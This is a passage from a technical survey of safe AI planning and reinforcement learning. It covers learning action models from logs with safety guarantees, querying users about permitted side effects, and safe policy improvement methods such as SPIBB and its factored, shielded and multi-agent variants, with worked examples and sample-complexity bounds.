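"Safe" here means that the action works and leads to the predicted state. If a worker once sawed with the guard up and wasn't injured, the log records a success, and the learner permanently removes the guard from its conditions for sawing.

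### The harmful combination, without the harm

In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no variables, action $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. If harm counts as failure, the precondition of $a$ is "$X_1=0$ or $X_2=0$". The basic rule cannot express this because it assumes a list of values that must all hold. One success with $X_1=0,X_2=1$ and another with $X_1=1,X_2=0$ remove every condition on the two variables. Once the logs have removed the other conditions too, the learner allows $a$ at $X_1=X_2=1$ and does harm. An in-degree bound that is too low can have the same effect.

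Juba and colleagues point out that the learner can fix this by treating every "or" of up to $k$ values as a possible condition. With $k=2$ there are 200 possible conditions on the ten variables, instead of 20. The learner needs to see every pair of variables in each of its four settings, except $X_1=X_2=1$. Seven successes can be enough, for example in the states 1011111111, 1011100000, 1000011100, 0110010011, 0101001010, 0100100101 and 0000000000. Only the true condition is then left, so the learner allows $a$ in all 768 harmless states and in none of the 256 harmful ones. An equally cautious flat learner would allow $a$ only in those seven states.

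The earlier factored learners needed at least $m$ harmful trials here. This learner needs none, partly because it assumes that outcomes are certain, so one success is enough evidence, and partly because it refuses any action the logs do not cover. A larger $k$ makes it less likely that the learner cannot represent the true precondition, but it also requires more logs, since Juba and colleagues' bound grows with the $k$-th power of the model size.

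### Its own experience does not help

If the agent takes only the actions its model allows, every state in which it acts already meets all the conditions, so it never removes one, however long it runs. SafeMDP could enlarge its safe set by measuring safety near the boundary, but this learner can remove conditions only after someone else does something new.

Failures would not improve the safe model either. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) prove that when preconditions are linear inequalities, failed examples never enlarge the region in which an action is certain to be safe. Only a success can show that a condition is unnecessary, though a failure can confirm that one matters.

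NOAM, an algorithm by Mordoch and colleagues, can start without any logs. It keeps a safe model and an optimistic one. It first looks for a plan with the safe model. If there is none, it tries the optimistic model, and if that fails too, it takes a fixed number of exploratory steps. Mordoch and colleagues accept that potentially unsafe actions are unavoidable during exploration. In tests on nine standard domains, the learned models could solve most problems after fewer than 100 episodes. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes the same two kinds of model in general terms. The pessimistic model gives plans that work, and the optimistic model, which can also learn from failures, shows whether a plan might exist.

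### How many logs it takes

Safety does not depend on the number of logs. With none at all, the learner allows nothing and is perfectly safe. Stern and Juba's bound concerns usefulness instead. Suppose there are $n$ variables with at most $d$ values each and $|A|$ actions, and new problems come from the same distribution as the logged ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner can then solve a new solvable problem with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, provided it has seen

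$$m\ge\frac{2\ln d\,|A|}{\varepsilon}\left(n+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

logged runs. An unnecessary condition does damage only if many problems require the agent to violate it. But then many logged runs violate it too, and a single one is enough to remove it. The proof counts the possible lists of preconditions, at most $d^{\,n|A|}$, and shows that a list which often gets in the way is unlikely to survive $m$ runs.

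For ten yes-or-no variables, five actions and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 2,450 runs. With 20 variables it is about 3,830, although the number of states rises from about a thousand to about a million.

The learner's refusals can be unreliable even when $\varepsilon$ is small. If 90% of problems are solvable and the learner misses 5% of those, it finds no plan for 14.5% of all problems, although a plan exists for nearly a third of these.

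Juba and colleagues extended the method to actions with parameters, such as "load this package onto this truck", and called it SAM learning (for "safe action model"). What the learner finds out about one truck then applies to every truck. Their example has three such actions, for moving, loading and unloading. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, their bound requires 324 runs, however many trucks and packages there are. (This version assumes that no action has the same object in two roles. A more general one drops the assumption but can take exponential time to write out its model.)

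In practice SAM learning needed far less data. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, and it found the true model from one run in eleven of them and from two in the twelfth. FAMA, a learner without a safety guarantee, needed up to four runs. On one floor-painting problem, SAM learning needed 16 observed actions and FAMA needed 52. However, the experimenters stopped as soon as the learned model matched the true one, and a user without the true model cannot tell when that happens.

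### Chance, noise and numbers

If effects are random, a logged success no longer shows everything an action can do. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, keep the rule for preconditions and give each possible effect a range of probabilities. They assume that the effects on different variables are independent and that, once the preconditions hold, each variable's next value depends only on the action and its own present value. If an effect occurred in a fraction $\hat p$ of the $N$ logged uses where it was not already present, its range is

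$$\hat p\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $\delta'$ is the permitted error for a single effect. An effect that has never occurred gets the narrower range from 0 to $\ln(1/\delta')/N$. With ten variables, five actions and 95% confidence overall, an accident that did not happen in 100 logged uses may still have a probability of 7.6%. The planner then picks the policy whose lowest possible chance of reaching the goal is highest.

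Juba and Stern prove that the planner will do almost as well as whoever produced the logs, given a number of runs polynomial in the size of the problem. But for ten variables, five actions, ten-step runs and a permitted loss of 0.1 in the success rate, that number exceeds $10^{15}$.

The independence assumption also fails in the earlier example, where a power cut takes down two machines at once. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) drop this assumption and instead require each action to have only a few possible sets of effects, each of which may change any number of variables. In the power cut example, "nothing happens" and "both machines fail" would be two such sets. Deng and Juba guarantee that the learner permits an action only in states where its model is accurate.

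Errors in the logs are harder to handle. The basic learner removes conditions and never restores them, so a single false reading of "guard up" during a success would allow sawing with the guard up. Juba and colleagues believe the method can handle random sensor errors if their rate is known or equal for all variables, but then it is safe only with high probability. If the environment is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between variables, learning a safe model seems impossible, because the learner could not distinguish a true precondition with a faulty sensor from a variable that merely tends to have the same value.

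For numerical variables, a safe learner allows an action only within the region spanned by the values at which that action has succeeded. If a machine ran safely at 40 and 60 degrees, the learner allows it to run at any temperature in between. The N-SAM algorithm in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) forbids an action until it has more independent observations of that action than there are relevant numerical variables. Its successor, N-SAM*, can use an action after a single observation. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, by Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, covers learning from logs in which several agents act at the same time.

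### Asking before changing a variable

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent knows exactly what its actions do, but not which changes its user would mind. It uses linear programming to find the best policy that leaves all locked and unknown variables alone. The program solves for $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It maximises the total reward $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R(s,a)$, with $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a locked or unknown variable has changed.

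This policy may be slow, and the user could permit a better one. Asking about every unknown variable would be tedious, so the agent first works out which ones are relevant. A variable is relevant if the best policy would change it under some combination of the user's answers. In the example of the robot and the switch, the search goes as follows.

1. Plan as if all unknown variables were free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
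2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The best route now moves a box and opens a door, which makes both relevant.
3. Continue with other combinations of the relevant variables found so far, until every combination is covered and no new variable turns up.

The search finds four relevant variables: the carpet, two boxes and the door. A third box and another door never appear in a best route, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The search can also skip some combinations of the relevant variables. If the best route with the carpet locked does not touch the second box, the best route stays the same when that box is locked as well. This rule removes 11 of the 16 combinations in the example. In the worst case, each additional relevant variable still doubles the work.

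Suppose the robot may interrupt its user once, to ask about $k$ variables. Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question. For a question $q$, the maximum regret is

$$\mathrm{MR}(q)=\max_{\pi'}\Big(V^{\pi'}-\max_{\pi\in\Pi(q\cap C(\pi'))}V^{\pi}\Big).$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the best policies from the search that change at most $k$ unknown variables, $C(\pi')$ is the set of unknown variables that $\pi'$ changes, and $\Pi(\cdot)$ is the set of policies that change no unknown variables outside the given set. In the formula, an adversary permits changes to exactly the variables in $C(\pi')$. If the robot asked about only some of those variables, it has to use a worse policy.

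Suppose the routes have these invented values: 8 for moving the first box and opening the door, 7 for crossing the carpet, 6 for moving the second box and opening the door, 4 for opening the door alone, and 0 for a long way round that needs no permission. The robot may ask about two variables. A greedy robot asks about the first box and the door, which the best route needs. If the user minds the door but not the carpet, it gets 0 when it could have had 7. Asking about the carpet and the door has a maximum regret of 4, lower than any other pair, which occurs if the user permits moving the first box and opening the door but not crossing the carpet.

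Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the best question without checking every set of $k$ variables. In tests on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, it always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, whose computing time rose steeply with $k$. A greedy method adapted from earlier work was often just as good when $k$ was small but did worse as $k$ grew. When the robot could ask about almost everything, all the methods did well, even random questions. The algorithm's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant variables. Shortcuts in this computation can make the question less useful, but the robot stays safe because it acts only on permissions it has.

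### When no safe policy is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe policy the robot already has. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the robot must first find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, by asking the user about one variable at a time. The robot has an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

Suppose there are two routes to the switch. One crosses carpets 1 and 2, the other carpets 1 and 3. No safe policy exists if each route contains a locked carpet, so a "no" for carpet 1 is enough to prove that none exists, as is a "no" for both carpets 2 and 3. To prove that a safe policy does exist, the robot looks for *irreducible infeasible sets*, which are sets of variables that block every route if they are all locked but leave a route open if any one of them is free. In the example, these sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The robot has a safe route once it has a "yes" for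 at least one carpet in each set. It therefore faces two covering problems and can't tell in advance which one it will be able to complete.

Zhang and colleagues' simpler rule scores each variable by its expected progress on both:

$$h(i)=p_i\,\frac{\text{blocking sets containing } i}{\text{blocking sets left}}+(1-p_i)\,\frac{\text{routes containing } i}{\text{routes left}},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the user permits the change. If $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=p_3=0.6$, carpet 1 scores 0.75 and the others 0.5. Starting with carpet 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, the best possible. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be allowed starts with carpet 2 or 3 and needs 2.24.

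The rule can ask more questions than necessary when one answer is very likely. With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=p_3=0.1$, it again starts with carpet 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second rule also takes into account the probability that a safe policy exists. It starts with carpet 2, because a proof that none exists is likely, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

In 6-by-6 grids with up to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy, and the second came closer. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule. Simpler rules did as well only in special cases, such as when the user was likely to permit most changes. In 10-by-10 grids with 40 carpets, finding the optimal strategy was infeasible, and Zhang and colleagues limited the search for routes and blocking sets to five seconds. The second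 rule still did best when measured against an ideal questioner who knew the answers beforehand.

### What the agent must already know

Both papers by Zhang and colleagues assume that permission to change one variable gives no information about whether the robot may change another, and that variables change only when the robot changes them. Their most important assumption is that the robot knows the dynamics. If it did not know that its wheels dirty carpets, it would cross the carpet without asking.

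Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that deployed agents often have no such prior knowledge of their side effects. They also object to a robot stopping work whenever side effects are unavoidable. A user might accept some dirt on a rug if the clean route took ten times as long. In their method, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback and avoids them as far as it can without exceeding a set loss in task performance. The method is meant for effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. If a forbidden change could injure somebody and the robot has no safe policy, it should stop and report this.

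The two lines of work could be combined, because a safe action model predicts exactly which variables each permitted action changes. A robot could learn such a model from logs and then ask its user about the changes its plans would make. But its list of relevant variables might be incomplete, because it would miss any plan that needs an action the model does not yet permit.

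## Improving a running policy from logged data when the dependencies are known (2019)

Stern and Juba's learner takes only actions that it can prove safe from its logs, so it may find no plan. If a baseline policy is already in operation, a learner can instead follow that policy wherever the data are too sparse.

Safe policy improvement is the problem of computing a new policy $\pi$ from a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and the logs it produced, such that

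$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}\ge V^{\pi_b}-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $V$ is the expected return in the true environment from the starting state, $\zeta$ is the loss the operator will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a larger loss. The learner makes no trials, so the condition covers only the policy it produces. Simão argues that such a guarantee matters in practice because operators will be hard to persuade to switch to a policy that might do much worse.

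### Copying the baseline where data are short

The simplest approach is to estimate a model from the logs and compute the best policy for it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017; final version 2019) tested this in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* on a 5-by-5 grid where a quarter of all moves go in the wrong direction. They ran the experiment 100,000 times with new logs each time. On average the computed policy beat the baseline, but in the worst 1% of runs it did very badly, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained them only once or twice. If such an action happened to turn out well in the logs, the computed policy relied on it.

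Their own method, SPIBB, allows the new policy to differ from the baseline only where the logs contain enough evidence:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
2. Call a pair $(s,a)$ known if it occurs at least $m$ times in the logs.
3. For every pair that is not known, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
4. Among all policies that obey step 3, find the one with the highest expected return in the estimated model.

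Suppose in some state the baseline picks action A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and the logs contain enough examples of A and B but not of C. The new policy must keep C at 0.2. It gives the remaining 0.8 to A or B, whichever has the higher estimated value.

Factored Rmax uses the same test to decide which pairs are known, but assumes that unknown pairs have the highest possible value. Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as its pessimistic counterpart, a "knows what it knows" learner that uses the baseline policy whenever it would otherwise answer ⊥ ("I don't know").

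The rule also preserves the baseline's bad choices. If C has been tried fewer than $m$ times and has done damage every time, the new policy still takes it with probability 0.2. Laroche and colleagues therefore tested a relaxed variant that gives an unknown action *at most* its baseline probability, so the learner can drop C if C looks worse than A or B. The proof of safety does not cover this variant, but in most of their experiments it was both safer and better than the original. A later paper, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), replaces the cut-off at $m$ with a limit on how far the policy can move from the baseline, which depends on how uncertain each state-action pair is.

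How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. On random problems with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to beat, and the simple approach did so safely, while SPIBB was too cautious when the logs were small. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. In the grid, a learner that chose the policy with the best worst case, with no baseline to fall back on, stayed in the centre, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

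SPIBB's theory assumes that the learner knows the baseline policy's action probabilities and that the baseline produced the logs. If people made the decisions and nobody wrote down their policy, the learner can estimate it from the logs. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves guarantees for this case and reports little loss of performance.

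### Counting components instead of pairs

Simão and Spaan keep SPIBB's rule but change how the learner counts samples. Factored SPIBB takes the dependency structure as an extra input. Like factored Rmax, it estimates the components and decides which state-action pairs are known, but it does so from the logs. For unknown pairs, the new policy copies the baseline, as in SPIBB.

In the eight-machine ring, the component "machine 1 and both its neighbours have failed, and nobody reboots machine 1" occurs in 32 states with eight possible actions each, giving 256 state-action pairs. The learner leaves all these pairs to the baseline until the logs contain the component often enough. All 256 can then become known together, if their other components are known too.

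The theorem has the same form for both algorithms. If the estimated transition distribution of every known pair is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in L1 distance, the new policy is safe in the sense defined above with

$$\zeta=\frac{4\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\big(\hat V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi_b}\big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the size of the return and $\hat V$ is the expected return in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the estimates. The bracket is the improvement the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

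What changes is the number of observations needed to reach a given $\varepsilon$. With $n$ variables, $|Q|$ components and $v_i$ possible values for variable $i$, the thresholds are

$$m_{\text{flat}}=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta},\qquad m_i=\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|Q|\,2^{v_i}}{\delta}.$$

The proof for the factored threshold has three steps:

1. For a single component with $N$ observations, the chance of an L1 error of $\varepsilon/n$ or more is at most $2^{v_i}\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/2n^2)$. Setting $N=m_i$ makes this exactly $\delta/|Q|$.
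2. There are $|Q|$ components, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $\delta$.
3. If none is, the error-addition lemma puts the product of the $n$ estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution.

Simão and Spaan take the rest of the proof from SPIBB, which treats a known action and any copied baseline moves that follow it as one long step.

### The thresholds for eight machines

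Take the ring of eight machines with $\delta=0.05$, and let actions share components.

| | Flat SPIBB | Factored SPIBB |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities to estimate | 2,304 pairs | 72 components |
| Observations needed of each | $376/\varepsilon^2$ | $1{,}108/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Quantities observed per step | 1 | 8 |
| Fewest steps that could be enough | $867{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ | $9{,}975/\varepsilon^2$ |

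(The final version of SPIBB's theorem has another factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which raises 376 to 378.)

The factored learner needs almost three times as many observations of each component as the flat learner needs of each pair. Its logarithm is smaller by a factor of about 22, because a machine has two possible next values while the network has 256 possible next states, but it needs $n^2=64$ times as many observations to keep the sum of eight errors small. It still needs 87 times less data in total, because it has far fewer quantities to estimate and observes eight of them at every step.

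That figure is a best case because it requires logs that cover all components evenly. Repeating the nine well-chosen trials described earlier $1{,}108/\varepsilon^2$ times would produce such logs, but a baseline that keeps the network healthy will rarely produce a log entry with three neighbouring machines down.

The comparison also depends on how good the flat bound is. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, showed that flat SPIBB needs much less data than its original analysis suggested. They rewrite a step with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way choices: the next state is either the first on the list or some other, then either the second or some other, and so on. Each choice has only two outcomes, so the term $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the logarithm. This happens only in the proof, and the algorithm stays as it was. The new threshold is

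$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

For the ring this gives $41/\varepsilon^2$ visits per pair, or about $94{,}700/\varepsilon^2$ steps in all, which cuts the factored learner's advantage from a factor of 87 to 9.5. The trick does not help the factored learner, because its components already have only two outcomes each. Counting the components separately for each action as well, as Simão's thesis does, gives 520 components. The factored learner then needs at least $98{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ steps, slightly more than the flat one.

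For eight machines, the theoretical case for factoring depends on sharing components across actions. The case is much stronger in larger networks. With 20 machines and shared components, the factored learner needs at best about 11,000 times fewer steps than the flat learner, even under the flat learner's improved bound.

### Taking an action that the logs never show in that state

Factored SPIBB can choose an action in a state where the baseline never took it, but flat SPIBB cannot, because it never treats a state-action pair with no log entries as known. If the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, flat SPIBB can therefore only return the baseline.

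Suppose the baseline in the ring always reboots the failed machine with the lowest number. When machines 3 and 5 are down, it reboots machine 3, so the logs contain no case of rebooting machine 5 in that state. The factored learner can still predict what would happen, because each piece of the prediction occurs somewhere else in the logs:

- The baseline reboots machine 5 whenever only machine 5 is down.
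- It leaves machine 3 down between two working neighbours whenever machine 1 is also down, because it then reboots machine 1 first.
- The other six machines are left alone in the same surroundings each time the baseline reboots machine 3 in this very state.

If each of these components has enough observations, the pair is known and the new policy may reboot machine 5 first.

The learner cannot do this everywhere. The baseline always reboots machine 1 when it is down, so the logs contain no cases where machine 1 is down and not rebooted. Every alternative to rebooting it is therefore unknown in all 128 states where machine 1 is down, and the new policy has to keep rebooting it, even with more logs from the same baseline.

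The same test keeps the learner away from the harmful combination in the invented example with ten yes-or-no variables, where action $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. Suppose an eleventh variable records harm, and the baseline has never taken $a$ with $X_1=X_2=1$. The component that predicts harm in that setting then has no observations, so the learner follows the baseline in all 512 states of the eleven variables with $X_1=X_2=1$, and the baseline never takes $a$ there. Factored Rmax would try $a$ in those states. Factored SPIBB can extend the use of $a$ to harmless states that are absent from the data, without any harmful trials.

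This depends on the structure being right. If harm depended on $X_1$ and $X_2$ but the designer had listed only $X_1$ as its parent, log entries with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=0$ would be enough for the learner to treat the harmful pairs as "known" and harmless. Flat SPIBB would not make this mistake, since it never acts on a pair without log entries for that pair. The factored learner gives up this protection against a wrong model in order to generalize.

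### Experiments on Taxi and SysAdmin

Simão and Spaan compared the algorithms on two problems with known structure, Taxi and the eight-machine SysAdmin ring. In Taxi, a driver collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid. The problem has four variables, 500 states and six actions. In two of the three experiments, the baseline chose actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, so that the logs contained examples of every action.

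On Taxi, flat SPIBB needed 50 logged trajectories to improve on the baseline, Factored SPIBB needed 20, and the relaxed factored variant needed five. The average returns with 50 trajectories are shown below, where "no fallback" means the learner takes the best policy for its estimated model.

| Algorithm | Mean | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Flat, no fallback | −16.43 | −27.24 |
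| Flat SPIBB | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Flat SPIBB, relaxed | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Factored, no fallback | 5.56 | −4.71 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.94 | −9.72 |
| Factored SPIBB, relaxed | −1.08 | −4.32 |

Flat SPIBB had barely improved, while Factored SPIBB had gained about 20 points. The factored learner without a fallback to the baseline did even better in both columns, and fell below the baseline only when the logs contained few trajectories. Much of the gain therefore comes from the structure, and copying the baseline lowers the return somewhat once the logs are large enough. An operator with only one set of logs cannot easily tell whether it is large enough.

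The results on SysAdmin were similar. The factored algorithms stopped falling back on the baseline somewhere between 20 and 200 trajectories of 40 steps each. Flat SPIBB, with the threshold used there, would need at least 2,880 trajectories before every state-action pair was known.

The third experiment used a deterministic baseline on SysAdmin that always took the second-best action, which left room for improvement in every state. Only the factored algorithms improved on it.

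Results on other problems suggest that fallback rules like these are practical for more than small, tabular problems. Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using the distance between states to estimate how familiar each state-action pair was. Without a fallback, the network did worse on average than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, the new policy beat the baseline both on average and in the worst 10% of runs.

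### Thresholds far below the theory

The experiments do not test the theorem, because their thresholds are much too low for it to apply. Simão and Spaan used thresholds of 10 for the flat algorithm and 20 for the factored one on Taxi, and 50 and 10 on SysAdmin. For the SysAdmin ring, the factored algorithm's 10 observations per component give $\varepsilon=10.5$, and the flat algorithm's threshold of 50 gives $\varepsilon=2.7$. The L1 distance between two distributions is never more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing in either case.

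The theoretical guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Simão and Spaan used, keeping the error term below a tenth of $V_{\max}$ requires $\varepsilon=0.00025$, which takes about 18 billion observations of each component. The improved flat bounds are also impractical. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, a problem with 100 states and four actions still needs more than 10 million samples per state-action pair.

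Simão and Spaan instead searched for the lowest threshold at which each algorithm remained safe in simulation. An operator without an accurate simulator can't do that. Ten observations also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a machine fails one time in twenty, there is a 60% chance that ten observations include no failures, and the learner would then estimate the probability of failure as zero.

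The low thresholds also affect the comparison. On SysAdmin, the factored algorithm worked with a threshold one fifth of the flat algorithm's, although in theory it needs a higher one, and this difference explains part of its lead. On Taxi, the factored algorithm learned faster even with the higher threshold, which is better evidence for factoring.

### Harm that a good average can hide

Even if the theorem applied, it would guarantee only the average return. Suppose the baseline earns 10 in every episode and never causes an accident, while the new policy earns 11 in 99% of episodes and has an accident that loses 50 in the other 1%. The new policy's expected return is 10.39, so it counts as a safe improvement.

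The 1% quantiles in the table do not reveal such accidents, because Simão and Spaan scored each policy by its average return over 1,000 simulated episodes, which can hide a bad episode. They repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times, so the quantiles show how low a policy's average return may be if the logs are unlucky.

The algorithms in these experiments were also given the reward function. Simão and Spaan say a learner could estimate it too if it is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables, but the learner would then also need data on how much accidents reduce the reward.

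In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB does not limit the chance of reaching an unsafe state. They add a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the learner starts optimising. The designer must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

1. For every possible transition, compute an interval from the logs that contains the true probability with high confidence.
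2. For every action, find the lowest probability, over all models within the intervals, of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. This calculation assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards.
3. Forbid the action unless that probability is above $1-\theta$.
4. Remove forbidden actions from the baseline as well, share their probability among the permitted ones, and run SPIBB.

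An action with few log entries has wide intervals, so the shield will usually forbid it if it could lead to an unsafe state. With 800 possible transitions, 90% confidence and $\theta=0.2$, the logs must contain about 120 accident-free uses of such an action before the shield can permit it.

When logs were small, shielded SPIBB generally did better than SPIBB across four test problems, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. On the largest problem, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the *average* unshielded run at every log size.

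The shield evaluates each action only by the risk from that point on, so a policy could take one permitted risk after another. With $\theta=0.2$, the value in three of the four tests, an agent that took four independent risks of just under 20% each would have only about a 41% chance of avoiding an accident. When no action meets the limit, the shield permits the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe.

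Galesloot and colleagues compute their intervals separately for each state and action, so their method does not benefit from factored structure. The shield needs the most data about the actions that a careful baseline avoids.

### Shared probabilities and many agents

Other successors of SPIBB use more of what the designer knows. The designer may know, for instance, that a robot on an icy grid slips with the same probability in every cell, without knowing that probability. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) let the designer give transitions with equal probabilities the same label. Their method pools the log entries of all state-action pairs whose outcomes carry the same labels. On a grid world and a game of rock-paper-scissors, it needed over a hundred times less data than SPIBB.

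Pooling also spreads mistakes, because an unlucky estimate of the slip probability is wrong in every cell at once. On three of the test problems, some sets of logs led to policies worse than the baseline, and the drop was larger with pooling than without. A higher threshold reduced the drop. The losses were within the theorem's limit, but the limit is too loose for this to mean much. On Taxi, with a threshold of 200, it allowed a loss of about 2,895. Factored SPIBB shares components between states, so it has the same weakness.

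Engelen and colleagues also need less data because they discard actions that cannot be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. They compare the highest return an action could bring, if every transition turned out as well as possible, with the return the agent can guarantee from the same state even if every transition turns out as badly as possible. If the first is lower, the learner needs no data on that action. This check uses only the rewards and the list of possible transitions, and on two of the problems it reduced the data needed by up to a factor of a hundred.

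With many agents, the number of actions is also a problem. If every machine in a network has its own administrator, an action is a list of every administrator's choice, and most such lists never occur in the logs. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends Factored SPIBB's counts to this case. Each component depends on a few variables and on the choices of the few agents who affect it, so the learner can pool log entries in which the other agents acted differently.

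Their algorithm applies the fallback rule by drawing a joint action from the baseline. If that action is unknown in the current state, the agents carry it out. If it is known, they exchange messages to find the best known joint action and take that instead. So each unknown action keeps its baseline probability, as SPIBB requires, and the best known action gets the remaining probability.

Bianchi and colleagues tested this on SysAdmin and drone delivery problems with up to $10^{41}$ states and $10^{16}$ joint actions. Factored SPIBB could not have handled problems of this size, because it lists every state to decide which pairs are known. The new algorithm avoids the list by simulating futures from the current state only. Its policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows, provided that the value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each involve only one or two agents.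 *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* proves a similar result for single agents without that condition.

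## Improving a running policy when the dependencies must be learned (2019)

Factored SPIBB needs a list of every variable's parents, and an expert may be unable to give the exact list when there are many variables. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan have the learner infer the parents from the baseline policy's logs. They use the structure learners from SLF-Rmax and Met-Rmax, two optimistic exploration algorithms, without the optimism.

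### One structure learner per variable and action

The algorithm takes as input the logs, the baseline policy, an accuracy $\varepsilon$, a permitted chance of error $\delta$ and a type of structure learner. It runs as follows, where $n$ is the number of variables and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

1. Create a structure learner for every variable and action. Each must predict to within $\varepsilon/n$, except with probability $\delta/(n|A|)$.
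2. Show each learner the log entries in which the agent took that learner's action.
3. For every state-action pair $(s,a)$, ask the $n$ learners for action $a$ to predict the next value of their variable.
4. If any of them answers ⊥ ("I don't know"), mark the pair as unknown and set the probability of every next state to zero.
5. Otherwise, multiply the $n$ predictions to get the distribution over next states.
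6. Among all policies that give each unknown action its baseline probability, return the one with the highest return in this model.

If the learners are given the parents, the algorithm is Factored SPIBB. A ring of nine machines has ten actions, so it needs 90 learners, one for each pairing of machine and action. Each learner uses only the log entries for its own action, so the algorithm does not share components across actions. Such sharing accounted for much of the saving in the eight-machine ring.

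A ⊥ from one learner makes the agent copy the baseline here, whereas in Met-Rmax it draws the agent towards the state-action pair. In the invented example with ten yes-or-no variables, action $a$ does harm exactly when $X_1=X_2=1$. If the baseline never takes $a$ in those states, the new policy won't either, as with Factored SPIBB. If $a$ were the best action there, the new policy would still not take it, even with more logs from the same baseline.

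### What the theorem requires

The safety theorem applies if the structure learners are KWIK learners, whose predictions are, with high probability, all accurate whatever inputs they receive. The chance that any of the $n|A|$ learners exceeds its error limit is then at most $\delta$. If none does, the $n$ errors in a product add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Simão and Spaan use this result in SPIBB's proof to obtain the same guarantee as for Factored SPIBB, with the same formula for the largest loss $\zeta$.

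In his thesis, Simão adds the condition that the learner is given the maximum in-degree $d$. If the designer sets $d$ too low, both structure learners can be wrong with high confidence, as in the exclusive-or example. The new policy may then depart from the baseline because of a false prediction.

The KWIK definition also limits the number of ⊥ answers, but that limit is of little use here because it relies on the learner seeing what happens after each ⊥, and a fixed set of logs may never contain that outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many trajectories the learner needs before it can improve the policy.

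The proof also seems to have a gap. SPIBB's argument treats a known action and the baseline moves copied after it as one long step, but the structure learners predict only the first move. Step 4 then omits everything that happens after an unknown action from the estimated return.

Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, and $\gamma=0.99$. The baseline goes right and reaches the goal in five steps, for a return of about −4.9. The learner can predict, from components seen elsewhere, that going left leads to a state the baseline has never visited. The effect of the baseline's action in that state is unknown, so the estimated return for going left includes only the first two steps and is −1.99. The new policy therefore goes left. If the baseline's action gets the agent stuck there, the true return is −100, even though every prediction for a known state-action pair was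 correct. Assuming the worst possible return after an action with an unknown effect would prevent this failure.

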